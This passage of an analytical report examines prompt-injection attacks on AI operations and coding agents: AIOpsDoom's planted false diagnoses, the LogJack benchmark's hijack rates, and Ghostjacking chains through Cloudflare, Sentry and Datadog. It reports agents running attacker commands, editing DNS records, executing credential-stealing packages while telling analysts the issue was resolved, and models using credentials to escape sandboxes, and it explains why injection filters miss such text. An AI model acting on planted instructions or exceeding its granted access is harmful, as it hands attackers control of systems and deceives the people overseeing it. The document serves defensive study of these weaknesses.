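| GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Overall, GPT-4o adopted the false diagnosis in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Pasquini and colleagues conclude from this difference that more capable models are safer, but most of it comes from one application. On the other two, GPT-4o adopted the false diagnosis in 58 of 60 runs and GPT-4.1 in 55 of 60, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

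HotelReservation was unusual because a visitor's text reached its telemetry only as part of a web address. Web addresses cannot contain spaces or most punctuation, so software replaces them with codes, which left the planted text badly garbled. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to this garbling, but GPT-4o followed the garbled text almost as often as the clean text. GPT-4.1 often disregarded the garbled text, and this accounts for most of the apparent gain in safety.

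The attack could succeed with few tainted records. Across the main runs, AIOpsDoom produced about 75 tainted records per 100 requests on SocialNet, 22 on HotelReservation and 5.5 on AstronomyShop, yet it still succeeded 92% of the time on AstronomyShop. The agent only has to come across one readable record, though AstronomyShop's large volume of clean telemetry made that less likely.

These percentages are the share of trials in which the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, as judged by a separate model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of those judgments by hand and found no errors. The share of systems an attacker would take over could be close to 90% if another agent applies every fix automatically, but much lower if an engineer asks why a website needs software from an unfamiliar source.

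Bilal and colleagues describe a deployment in which every change must pass policy checks and a trial rollout to a small part of the system, with an automatic rollback if something breaks. The trial rollout would catch a fix that takes the website down. It would probably miss a malicious package that works normally, but a fixed list of approved package sources would block that package regardless of the agent's diagnosis.

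The 90% figure may also be out of date, because the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Canale's attacks on Gemini 4 succeeded far less often, though on a different task. Newer models may also be better at resisting false diagnoses, but the AIOpsDoom experiments don't show how much better.

### Why injection detectors missed it

Pasquini and colleagues also tested the attacks against three prompt injection detectors, which checked every line of output that the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses. DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15%.

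The detectors look for text that tries to replace the model's task, but a false diagnosis supports that task. A sentence that blames an outage on a recent update is suspicious only to someone who knows that there was no such update or that a stranger wrote the sentence, and a detector that sees only that line has neither piece of information. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a second reason, that developers train these detectors mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from telemetry.

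None of the detectors flagged a clean line. Since they also made so few catches, there may have been room to make them more sensitive, but the paper reports only one result for each. A more sensitive detector would still have to distinguish a planted diagnosis from a real one, and real error messages sometimes suggest a cause or a fix. Koetzle and Pasquini go further in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a post for RSAC, stating that standard injection defences won't help against this kind of manipulation.

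### AIOpsShield: removing the text

AIOpsShield, the researchers' own defence, does not try to recognise hostile text. It works out which fields a visitor can write to and hides their contents from the agent, whatever they contain. The setup takes place before the agent goes into service:

1. The defender runs the crawler and fuzzer from AIOpsDoom against their own application, with a harmless unique marker in place of the false diagnosis.
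2. AIOpsShield collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. It also looks for simple variants, such as different capitalisation or base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits.
3. For each kind of record that contains the marker, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It also names the variable parts, for example "timestamp" or "username". Where a record already has a strict structure, ordinary code derives the pattern and the model only supplies the names.
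4. AIOpsShield marks as untrusted every part in which the marker appeared.

Using a language model here is less risky because the records contain test strings and no text from real visitors. The setup gives the model five versions of each record, with random characters in place of the marker, so that the pattern will handle unusual input. Code then tests the pattern and returns it to the model if it fails. Pasquini and colleagues still call the process a heuristic and advise checking the patterns by hand.

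Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts everything that the agent's tools return. If a record matches one of the patterns, it replaces the untrusted parts with numbered placeholders. A failed login might change like this:

```
Before:  Login failed.  User: (text the visitor sent)  Client: 203.0.113.44
After:   Login failed.  User: User#12                  Client: 203.0.113.44
```

The same text always gets the same placeholder, including in later investigations, so the agent can still tell whether one username failed forty times or forty usernames failed once each. The stored logs do not change, so an engineer can look up the text that User#12 replaced.

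Attackers can get past a keyword scrubber by rewording their text, but rewording doesn't help here because the defence removes the whole field. Pandey and Bhujang reach a similar conclusion from their own experiment, that the most important defences separate field provenance from instructions before the model reads anything.

The setup produced 84 patterns for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The last number is high for a demonstration shop with little more than a dozen services, and a team listing the patterns from memory would surely miss some. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

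### What could still get through

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIOpsDoom and AIOpsShield use the same crawler and fuzzer. The setup had therefore already tested the fields that the attack would use. The result confirms that the replacement step works, but it doesn't estimate how many unprotected fields an attacker with different tools would find.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that coverage depends on how thoroughly the setup explores the application. They argue that the defender has the advantage because it can read the source code and an attacker usually cannot. This is true, but the defender has to find every field, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. The defender also has to repeat the work whenever a new release changes what the application logs.

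The fuzzer, as described, likely has a gap because it alters only the headers that the crawler's browser sent, plus an invented one. Browsers do not normally send a forwarding header, so the test would never put the marker there. On a site that accepts this header from anyone, the setup would wrongly treat the source address as trusted. A defender who knows about the problem can add the header to the test.

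A missed field is serious because AIOpsShield changes only records that match a pattern and lets the rest through unchanged. Withholding unmatched records would be safer but would also hide new kinds of errors, which may be the ones the agent most needs to see.

The researchers list other attacks that AIOpsShield does not stop:

- An attacker may reach the agent through something other than telemetry, for instance by poisoning another source that it reads.
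- An attacker who compromises the software supply chain or installs a malicious tool for the agent can plant text that the setup never saw.
- Some telemetry may have no regular structure, in which case no pattern will reliably separate the visitor's text from the rest.

Tickets seem to belong in the first group. If customers can report problems, an attacker can activate the agent by filing a ticket that describes an invented fault and its supposed cause. Replacing that description with a placeholder would leave the agent with nothing to investigate.

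AIOpsShield also doesn't stop an attacker from producing a flood of errors and choosing when it happens and which alert rule it triggers. The agent no longer finds a ready-made explanation for the errors, but it still has to respond to an incident the attacker arranged.

### Does the visitor's text matter to a diagnosis?

AIOpsShield removes information, so it is useful only if the agent can work without that information. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 12 AIOpsLab tasks without attacks, using a Flash agent with GPT-4.1. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. They conclude that the effect on normal work is negligible.

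The test is much weaker than those totals imply. All 12 tasks come from two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and a missing database user. Visitors' input caused neither, so removing their text could hardly have affected the results.

On five of the tasks, the agent failed every run even without AIOpsShield, so the defence could not have lowered the agent's score on them. Those five include all three tasks labelled "analysis", which appear to ask for the root cause, and the agent failed every run of these with AIOpsShield too. The test gives some evidence that AIOpsShield doesn't interfere with noticing or locating these two faults, but almost none about its effect on diagnosis.

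The premise is still plausible for many operational problems, since a full disk, an expired certificate or a crashed database looks the same whatever visitors type. The premise fails when the input causes the fault. If a booking form crashes on surnames that contain an apostrophe, the agent could see from the placeholders that Guest#8 fails every time and Guest#9 never does, but it could not see the apostrophe.

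Security work has many more cases like this. In the online shop's alert, the database code in the query string is the attack. If the query string were hidden, the agent would still have the firewall's rule identifier, the source address and the count of 37 blocked requests, so it could report that the firewall had detected SQL injection 37 times. But an analyst triages the alert to find out whether the firewall was right, and the agent could not tell, because an innocent search for a book about databases might trigger the same rule.

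How much placeholders weaken an agent's detection depends on the attack. The agent can still detect password guessing fairly well, because the pattern lies in how often logins fail and how many accounts they involve. DNS tunnelling would be harder to recognise, since a placeholder hides the length and random appearance of the names being looked up. Phishing is affected most, because the agent cannot judge an email it is not allowed to read.

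When the standard injection commands failed in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the agent often recognised that the website was under attack. In a report from one of those runs, printed in the extended version of their paper, the agent based this conclusion partly on the nonsensical paths in the requests. It recommended limiting the rate of requests and reviewing the firewall rules, which was roughly the right response. AIOpsShield would have replaced those paths with placeholders, removing one of the agent's clues to the attack, though the agent would still have seen many failed requests, possibly from a single address.

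The researchers expect their attack to transfer readily to AI-driven SOCs because those systems gather and process telemetry in much the same way, but they leave testing this to future work. They do not address whether AIOpsShield would transfer too. Its third assumption, that visitors' text has limited use, is much harder to justify in a SOC.

Ordinary code could partly remedy this by examining the hidden text and passing the agent a few facts about it, such as its length or whether it contains database commands. Attackers could influence those facts through their wording, but they could not use a number or a yes-or-no answer to recommend a package. However, the agent would depend on somebody having thought of the right facts in advance.

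Another option is to keep the text and record its source. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose that the code around the model attach a source label to data as soon as a tool returns it, and keep that label through every later summary and memory. The code has to create the label because an attacker can write a false statement of origin into the text. They cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check should have flagged.

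Labels preserve the evidence that AIOpsShield removes, but they also leave the false diagnosis where the model can read it. They help when other code acts on them, for example by refusing to install a package when the only reason to install it came from a visitor. Summaries make labels harder to use. Shah and Kathrotia note that if a summary inherits the lowest trust level among its sources, one untrusted record makes the whole summary untrusted. In a SOC, where nearly every incident includes something an outsider wrote, that rule would mark almost everything the agent produces as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim.

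## A cloud debugging agent that can run commands

In the AIOpsDoom experiments, the agent proposed a repair and an engineer or a second agent had to apply it. A cloud debugging agent often does both. When a service running in the cloud fails, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and runs commands to fix it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how often such agents run a command that an attacker has planted in what they read. The rate ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the model. A short instruction not to fix anything brought it close to zero for every model but one.

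### What LogJack contains

LogJack is a benchmark of 42 payloads that Shah placed in real resources in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Ten are benign controls and 32 are attacks. Of the attacks, 26 are meant to widen someone's permissions, steal data, change settings or create new resources. The other six are meant to make the victim's machine run the attacker's program (remote code execution).

The obvious attacks include an explicit claim to override the agent's instructions. The disguised ones pair a false diagnosis of an error with an exact command to run, presented as the official fix with a reference to an invented company procedure. A third group splits the command across lines or hides it in structured data.

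The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The command tools recorded each command without executing it, and a trial ended at the first dangerous command. Shah tested eight models under three system prompts. Shah invited the agent to investigate and fix problems in the "active" prompt, told it only to report in the "passive" prompt, and told it to carry out any fix directly in the "encouraged" prompt. Shah ran each payload five times, for a total of 160 attack trials and 50 benign trials per model under each prompt.

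Shah put the payloads straight into the cloud resources, so the benchmark tests how the agent handles a payload that is already there, not whether an attacker could get it there. A visitor can get text into an application's log by causing an error, but 15 of the 32 attacks sit in incident reports, software build output or records of account activity, where an ordinary visitor can seldom put text. In the application log that Shah prints, the planted text takes up the whole error message, whereas a visitor usually controls only one value inside it.

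### Hijacked or influenced

The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the agent runs any dangerous command. A command counts as dangerous if it matches one of a list of text patterns for actions such as changing permissions, accessing credentials and running destructive operations. Shah admits this method is brittle.

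| Model | Hijack rate, active prompt | Influence rate, active prompt | Dangerous commands on benign records, active prompt | Hijack rate, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
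| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The benign records show that the influence rate includes commands no attacker asked for. Shah included some records of resolved incidents, which list the commands staff used, to test whether a model would run them again. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the benign trials, which would make it a poor choice for this job even if nobody attacked it. Opus 4.6 ran them slightly more often on benign records (18%) than on poisoned ones (15.6%), so its influence rate doesn't show that planted text made it more dangerous overall. Its hijack rate is more worrying, since 14 of its 25 dangerous commands in the attack trials were the attacker's own.

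For several other models, the hijack rate understates the problem. Kimi looks about as safe as Opus by that measure, but it ran dangerous commands in 42.5% of attack trials and in none of the benign ones. Planted text presumably caused most of these, which would be either reworded versions of the attacker's command or attempts to fix a problem the text suggested. Sonnet shows a milder version of the same pattern, since it was never hijacked but ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 attack trials. Comparing attack and benign trials is rough because the benign records describe different faults. Running each case with and without the planted text, as Canale did, would have given a cleaner baseline.

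Shah calls the influence rate a lower bound because each trial stops at the first dangerous command. That seems to be a mistake, since one such command is enough for the trial to count. The early stop could instead lower the hijack rate, because if the model first runs a dangerous command of its own, the trial ends before the attacker's command can run.

Sonnet's 0% is also less certain than its published 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3% suggests. That interval treats the 160 trials as independent, but repeated runs of the same payload tend to give the same result. GPT-4o, for instance, resisted one obvious attack in all five runs and obeyed one disguised attack in all five. If runs of the same payload always gave the same result, Sonnet's 160 trials would amount to only 32 independent observations, and the interval would reach about 11%.

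On the remote code execution attacks, Llama and Gemini each ran a dangerous command in 29 of 30 active trials, and four other models did so less often. Neither Claude model ran one under any prompt. Devstral also failed by changing permissions, which it explained by stating that the logs documented the resolution. It had relied on the log to decide what to do as well as to learn what had happened.

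### Telling the agent only to report

The passive prompt is the active prompt plus two sentences: "Investigate and report your findings. Do not execute any fixes or remediation commands." The agent still has all five tools. Under this prompt, the seven models other than Llama ran the planted command in five of 1,120 trials.

Llama still ran it in 48 of 160 trials. On the benign records, the same instruction had reduced Llama's dangerous commands from 22 of 50 trials to none, so Llama could evidently apply the instruction, but the planted text often overrode it.

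Llama's remote code execution count fell from 29 of 30 to 19 of 30 under the encouraged prompt, even though that prompt orders the agent to execute fixes and should have made it easier to attack.

For most models, the instruction is still a simple and effective precaution against these payloads. But Shah used the same payloads under every prompt, so none was designed to get around a ban on repairs. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. At Gemini's 1.9% rate, fifteen independent attempts would give about a 25% chance of at least one success.

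### Noticing an attack and acting anyway

Sonnet pointed out an injection in 115 of its 160 active trials and Opus in 128. Since both also ran dangerous commands, Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities. The totals don't prove this, because Sonnet's 115 detections and 31 dangerous trials add up to 146, which is less than 160, so there may have been no trial with both. The same is true of Opus.

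A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. The model identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Despite detecting the attempted theft, Gemini apparently still treated the claim in the log that the setting needed changing as true.

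A warning from the model also has no effect by itself. In LogJack, as in many simple agents, the warning is only text in the conversation, and the command tools remain available on the next turn. A developer could add code that ends the run whenever the model reports an injection. This would stop some attacks, but it would also let an outsider halt an investigation by planting an obvious injection in the logs.

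### Filters that miss text inside a log

Many companies rely on a separate filter to find injections before the model reads them. Shah passed every tool result through four such filters and recorded their verdicts without blocking anything:

| Filter | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| Protect AI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus one false alarm on a benign record |
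| AWS Bedrock's guardrail | Does not inspect tool results |

The only attack Azure caught was an obvious one that announced an override. The filters detected the same payloads when Shah presented them without the log formatting. He suggests that timestamps, severity levels and service names make the text look like ordinary operational data, while the filters were trained mostly on blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

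This is the closest LogJack comes to comparing a chat box with an alert feed. A filter that would stop a sentence typed by a user can let the same sentence through in an error message. But Shah gives no counts for the isolated payloads, and he tested only how the filters classified them, not whether the agents would have been harder to fool in a chat. A user could also paste a formatted log into a chat box, so for Azure and Google the format may matter more than the channel.

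The AWS result has a simpler cause. Its filter doesn't check tool output, so it misses any attack that arrives in a log. That may suit a chatbot whose likely attacker is its user, but it leaves an agent that reads logs with no protection on its main input.

Pasquini and colleagues had already found that Microsoft's filter missed every false diagnosis in their telemetry. LogJack adds that explicit commands also get through, as long as they look like part of a log. Shah reported the Model Armor bypass to Google, which replied that its reward programme for security reports doesn't cover ways around safety guardrails.

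### Attackers who adapt

Shah wrote his payloads by hand and never revised them in response to a model's answers. They beat the filters, but low success rates against fixed payloads are weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this directly on twelve published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves.

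Their automated attacks work as a loop. A program proposes a text, tries it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write better versions. In one variant, a language model revises the texts and the program keeps the most successful ones. In another, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the attacks. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

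Two of the defences rely on prompt wording, as Shah's passive instruction does. Spotlighting uses delimiters to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Shah's passive prompt has been tested only against fixed attacks, so its 0 to 2% attack success rate could also rise under an adaptive search.

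The filters did little better. The search got past both Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, which Shah also tested, more than 90% of the time. DataSentinel, the research detector from the AIOpsDoom experiments, failed in every test. PIGuard, the toughest filter, still let 71% of the attacks through. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could catch them only if it also raised many more false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

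These attackers had large computing budgets, and when searching for text that would get past the filters, they could see each filter's confidence score. Someone writing into a company's logs would lack these advantages. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector or pay for Model Armor, then refine a text in private before sending it once.

Other tests suggest that LogJack's fixed payloads make the Claude models look more resistant than they are. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran its own attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 14% of the time against Sonnet and about 18% against Opus, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of published results. Those tests did not use cloud logs, but they suggest that Sonnet's 0% on LogJack does not mean it is immune.

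Results for one model also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

### What developers measured in late 2026

The models in LogJack are no longer the newest, but developers publish injection results for later ones in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 results put the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the two may use attacks of different strength, so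 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for OpenAI's previous generation, with few failures in chat and more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the rates as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. On the same test, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed adds that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding,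 tool use and graphical interfaces. The outside partners make the test more credible than a purely internal one, but Anthropic helped design it and published the comparison in which its own model came first.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, is more independent. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, although it also works with developers and built a dozen new tests with Nvidia. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers compromising it within fifteen attacks 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, came last at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to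 the Kimi model that was hijacked only 11.9% of the time in LogJack.

A SOC that keeps its logs in-house for confidentiality, and so runs an open model on its own servers, may be choosing from the weaker models in the table. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also warned that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. This is relevant to SOCs because logs are full of text that looks like code.

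The best current models are much harder to hijack than most of those Shah tested. But these benchmarks mainly count the planted instructions a model carries out, so a model could score well and still accept a false statement about what caused an error. The published figures also don't include separate results for logs or alerts, so a SOC can't use them to estimate its own risk.

Low scores can also depend on who is attacking. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular system, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). Willison (2026) accepts a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt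 injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. Rehberger had arranged the files around the agent so that its own reasonable steps ran his code. A test made up of planted instructions would be unlikely to cover this kind of attack.

### Removing the tools

Shah's most reliable remedy is to remove the LogJack agent's two command tools, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The agent could still read the poisoned records and treat them as true, but it could not run anything, however well the attack was written. The passive prompt only tells the model not to use those tools, and Llama still used them in nearly a third of the attack trials.

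The removal has to be complete. A tool that accepts any AWS command isn't read-only just because it is labeled that way, so the account behind it must also lack permission to make changes. A general command line is even harder to restrict because it can download and run a program without touching the cloud account. An agent can also use stray credentials to get around its restrictions. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which required escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what an agent can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its November successor, Mythos 5.2.

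A read-only agent can still mislead people. It may recommend the attacker's command as the fix in its report, and an engineer may paste that command into a terminal. Shah recommends human confirmation before any change to infrastructure, but the engineer would see the same plausible error message and invented procedure number that misled the agent.

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, describes an intermediate design in *Inside the lethal trifecta* for the many teams that want an agent to make repairs. The agent chooses from a fixed list of operations and fills in their parameters, while a separate process holds the credentials and makes the call. Because the agent can't compose its own commands, it couldn't run most of LogJack's planted commands. McKerchar acknowledges that the agent can no longer improvise and that somebody has to define each operation in advance. He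 found no single project that supplies the whole design.

If the agent can only run fixed operations, the model still chooses their parameters. Text in a log can no longer make the agent download a program, but if one of the operations blocks an internet address, the text may still influence which address the agent blocks.

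## Ghostjacking: blocked requests and error reports that redirect commercial agents

Shah placed LogJack's payloads in the cloud records himself, so his work did not show whether an outsider could put them there. At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov of Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, showed that outsiders can plant text in records held by the commercial services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Coding agents connected to those services then changed a domain's records or ran the attackers' program. Tenet calls the technique Ghostjacking.

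Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings. Its researchers conclude that companies need software that monitors agents as they run, which is close to what Tenet sells. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Tenet's launch on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published its first attack of this kind. Other people can check the mechanism against how the products work, but they have to take Tenet's word for the success rates.

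### The fake error report

That first attack, which Tenet named Agentjacking, used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Many of these errors happen in a visitor's browser, so the web page has to contain a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that lets the browser send reports. The key can't be used to read reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone can copy it from the page and use it to report an error that never happened.

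Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes the rest of the attack. The researchers sent a report with a section headed "Resolution", laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent fetched the report, treated that section as guidance and ran the command in it. The command downloaded a package and ran it with the developer's privileges, so it could reach cloud keys and GitHub tokens. Sentry accepts arbitrary content from anyone with the key, so an outsider writes most of the report, whereas the stranger in the online shop's alert wrote only three fields and the firewall wrote the rest.

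Tenet reported a success rate of 85%. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives that figure for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex together, while Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. It is also unclear how many targets were tested. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the attack worked 85% of the time across more than 100 organisations. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code, which at 85% would require about 118 targets or more. The agents belonged to real organisations, including one worth roughly $250 billion according to TechSpective (2026), so the test is good evidence that vulnerable setups exist in working companies, but it doesn't show how common they are.

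The widely repeated figure of 2,388 exposed organisations is the number whose Sentry key Tenet found in public, and a public key is normal for Sentry's customers. Callahan reports that only 71 of the 2,388 appear in Tranco's ranking of the top million websites.

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. By 12 June, according to Callahan, Sentry had added a filter for one string but declined to change the platform, calling such a fix "technically not defensible". The filter, like any keyword filter, misses reworded text. Sentry's refusal seems partly justified, because it can't reliably tell a forged browser error from a real one when the browser runs on a stranger's machine. But Sentry also supplies the connector that passes the report to an agent, and that connector could mark which parts the sender wrote.

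### How a connector hides who wrote what

The agents reached Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. A service such as Sentry provides an MCP server, a program that offers tools and lists each one's name, description and parameters. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, the software sends the call to the server and puts the reply in the prompt.

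That reply is often a single block of text. Here is an invented error report, first as a service might store it and then as its connector might return it:

```
Stored:
  project:      shop-frontend
  first_seen:   09:14
  error_type:   (text the sender wrote)
  message:      (text the sender wrote)

Returned:
  # Issue in shop-frontend
  First seen: 09:14
  ## (text the sender wrote)
  (text the sender wrote, including any headings)
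```

The database stores each value in its own field, and the service's programmers know which fields the sender fills in. The reply separates the values only by its Markdown layout. Markdown marks headings with punctuation that anyone can type, so a sender can add a heading that looks exactly like the connector's own, which is how the false "Resolution" worked.

MCP also allows replies with named fields, which would make headings harder to fake. But a name like "message" still doesn't indicate to the model, or to any other code, that a stranger wrote the value. The connector would have to label each such field as written by a stranger.

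### From a blocked request to a changed domain

In the Cloudflare case the attacker doesn't need a key. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account of the chain:

1. The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall will refuse, with planted text in the User-Agent header. The text imitates the output of a security scanner and reports a fault in the site's DNS settings.
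2. One of Cloudflare's managed rules matches. The firewall answers with a 403 error, and the request never reaches the site.
3. Cloudflare logs the event and copies the header word for word.
4. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent fetches them through a connector that reads Cloudflare's data.
5. The agent takes the reported fault as real and "repairs" it through a second connector, which can change settings. It edits the site's A record, which translates the domain name into a server address, and adds a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another.
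6. The agent tells the analyst that it has resolved the issue.

The new records let the attacker receive the company's web traffic and email.

The block helped the attacker because the analyst asked about blocked requests, and an ordinary page view with the same header would not have been in that batch. Cloudflare's own rule had also flagged the request as suspicious, which gives the agent a reason to investigate it. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying "that block is what carries the attack in". Switching the rule off would only let real attacks through.

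The firewall stopped the request and was bypassed only later, when the changed records sent visitors to the attacker's server instead of through Cloudflare. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, however, presents the attack as a way around the firewall.

Access controls had no reason to intervene at any point after the block:

| Step | What the control checks | Result |
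|---|---|---|
| A stranger requests a page | Does the request match an attack rule? | Refused |
| The agent reads the events | May this account read firewall events? | Allowed |
| The agent edits the domain | May this account change DNS records? | Allowed |

All three results are correct. An access rule checks who is acting and on what, and here the right account was editing the right domain. It doesn't check the reason for the edit, which came from a stranger. Tenet described its June attack as "invisible to every security control", but that would be an exaggeration for this one, because a rule that raises an alert on any change to the main domain's address would catch the edit.

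### Nine times out of ten

Press accounts name two agents because, according to SC Media, Tenet ran the demonstration on Cursor but got the 90% success rate with Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Tenet describes the rate as "9 times out of 10", and none of the press accounts gives the number of trials. If nine of ten trials worked, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100, the range would be about 82% to 95%.

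The 90% figure is surprising because Sonnet 4.6 had a hijack rate of 0% under LogJack's active prompt. The software around the model differed, which may explain some of the gap. Shah's payloads were also fixed, whereas Tenet had one AI session devise an attack on another. According to Tenet's description, quoted by SecurityWeek, each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until the target ran the attack. It is unclear whether the Cloudflare text came from this process. If it did, the gap would resemble the one that Nasr and colleagues found between fixed and adaptive attacks.

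A rate like this measures how often a finished text works on one model in one setup. An attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a summary from another security vendor, also cautions against applying the result to every model and notes that nobody has confirmed an attack outside the tests.

### A public key for writing to Datadog

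Datadog, which collects logs and other telemetry, also issues keys called client tokens for use in web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these in page sources and response headers. The researchers used a token to write a fake "urgent diagnostic" entry that contained an error and a fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the suggested command, which downloaded and executed a package in one step. The package sent environment secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker.

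In the AIOpsDoom attack, the errors were real and only their explanation was false. Here the error is invented too, so an engineer who looked for affected users might find none, but the agent went straight to the fix without looking.

Press reports have blurred what Tenet counted. Infosecurity Magazine writes that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, apparently because 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. The counts need different amounts of extra evidence before they say anything about risk:

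| Reported count | What it measures | What an attack would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the Fortune 500 | Use of Cloudflare or Datadog | An agent connected to the service, with access that can do harm |
| 2,388 organisations | Public Sentry keys | An agent that reads the reports and can run commands |
| More than 2,700 tokens | Public Datadog keys | An agent that reads the logs and can run commands |
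| 48 organisations | A potentially susceptible Cloudflare connector setup | Planted text that works, and someone who asks for a review |

SC Media reports that the 48 include six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, or 1.2% of the Fortune 500. This is a minimum because Tenet may have missed some, but it is far below half.

### One agent's conclusion becomes another's evidence

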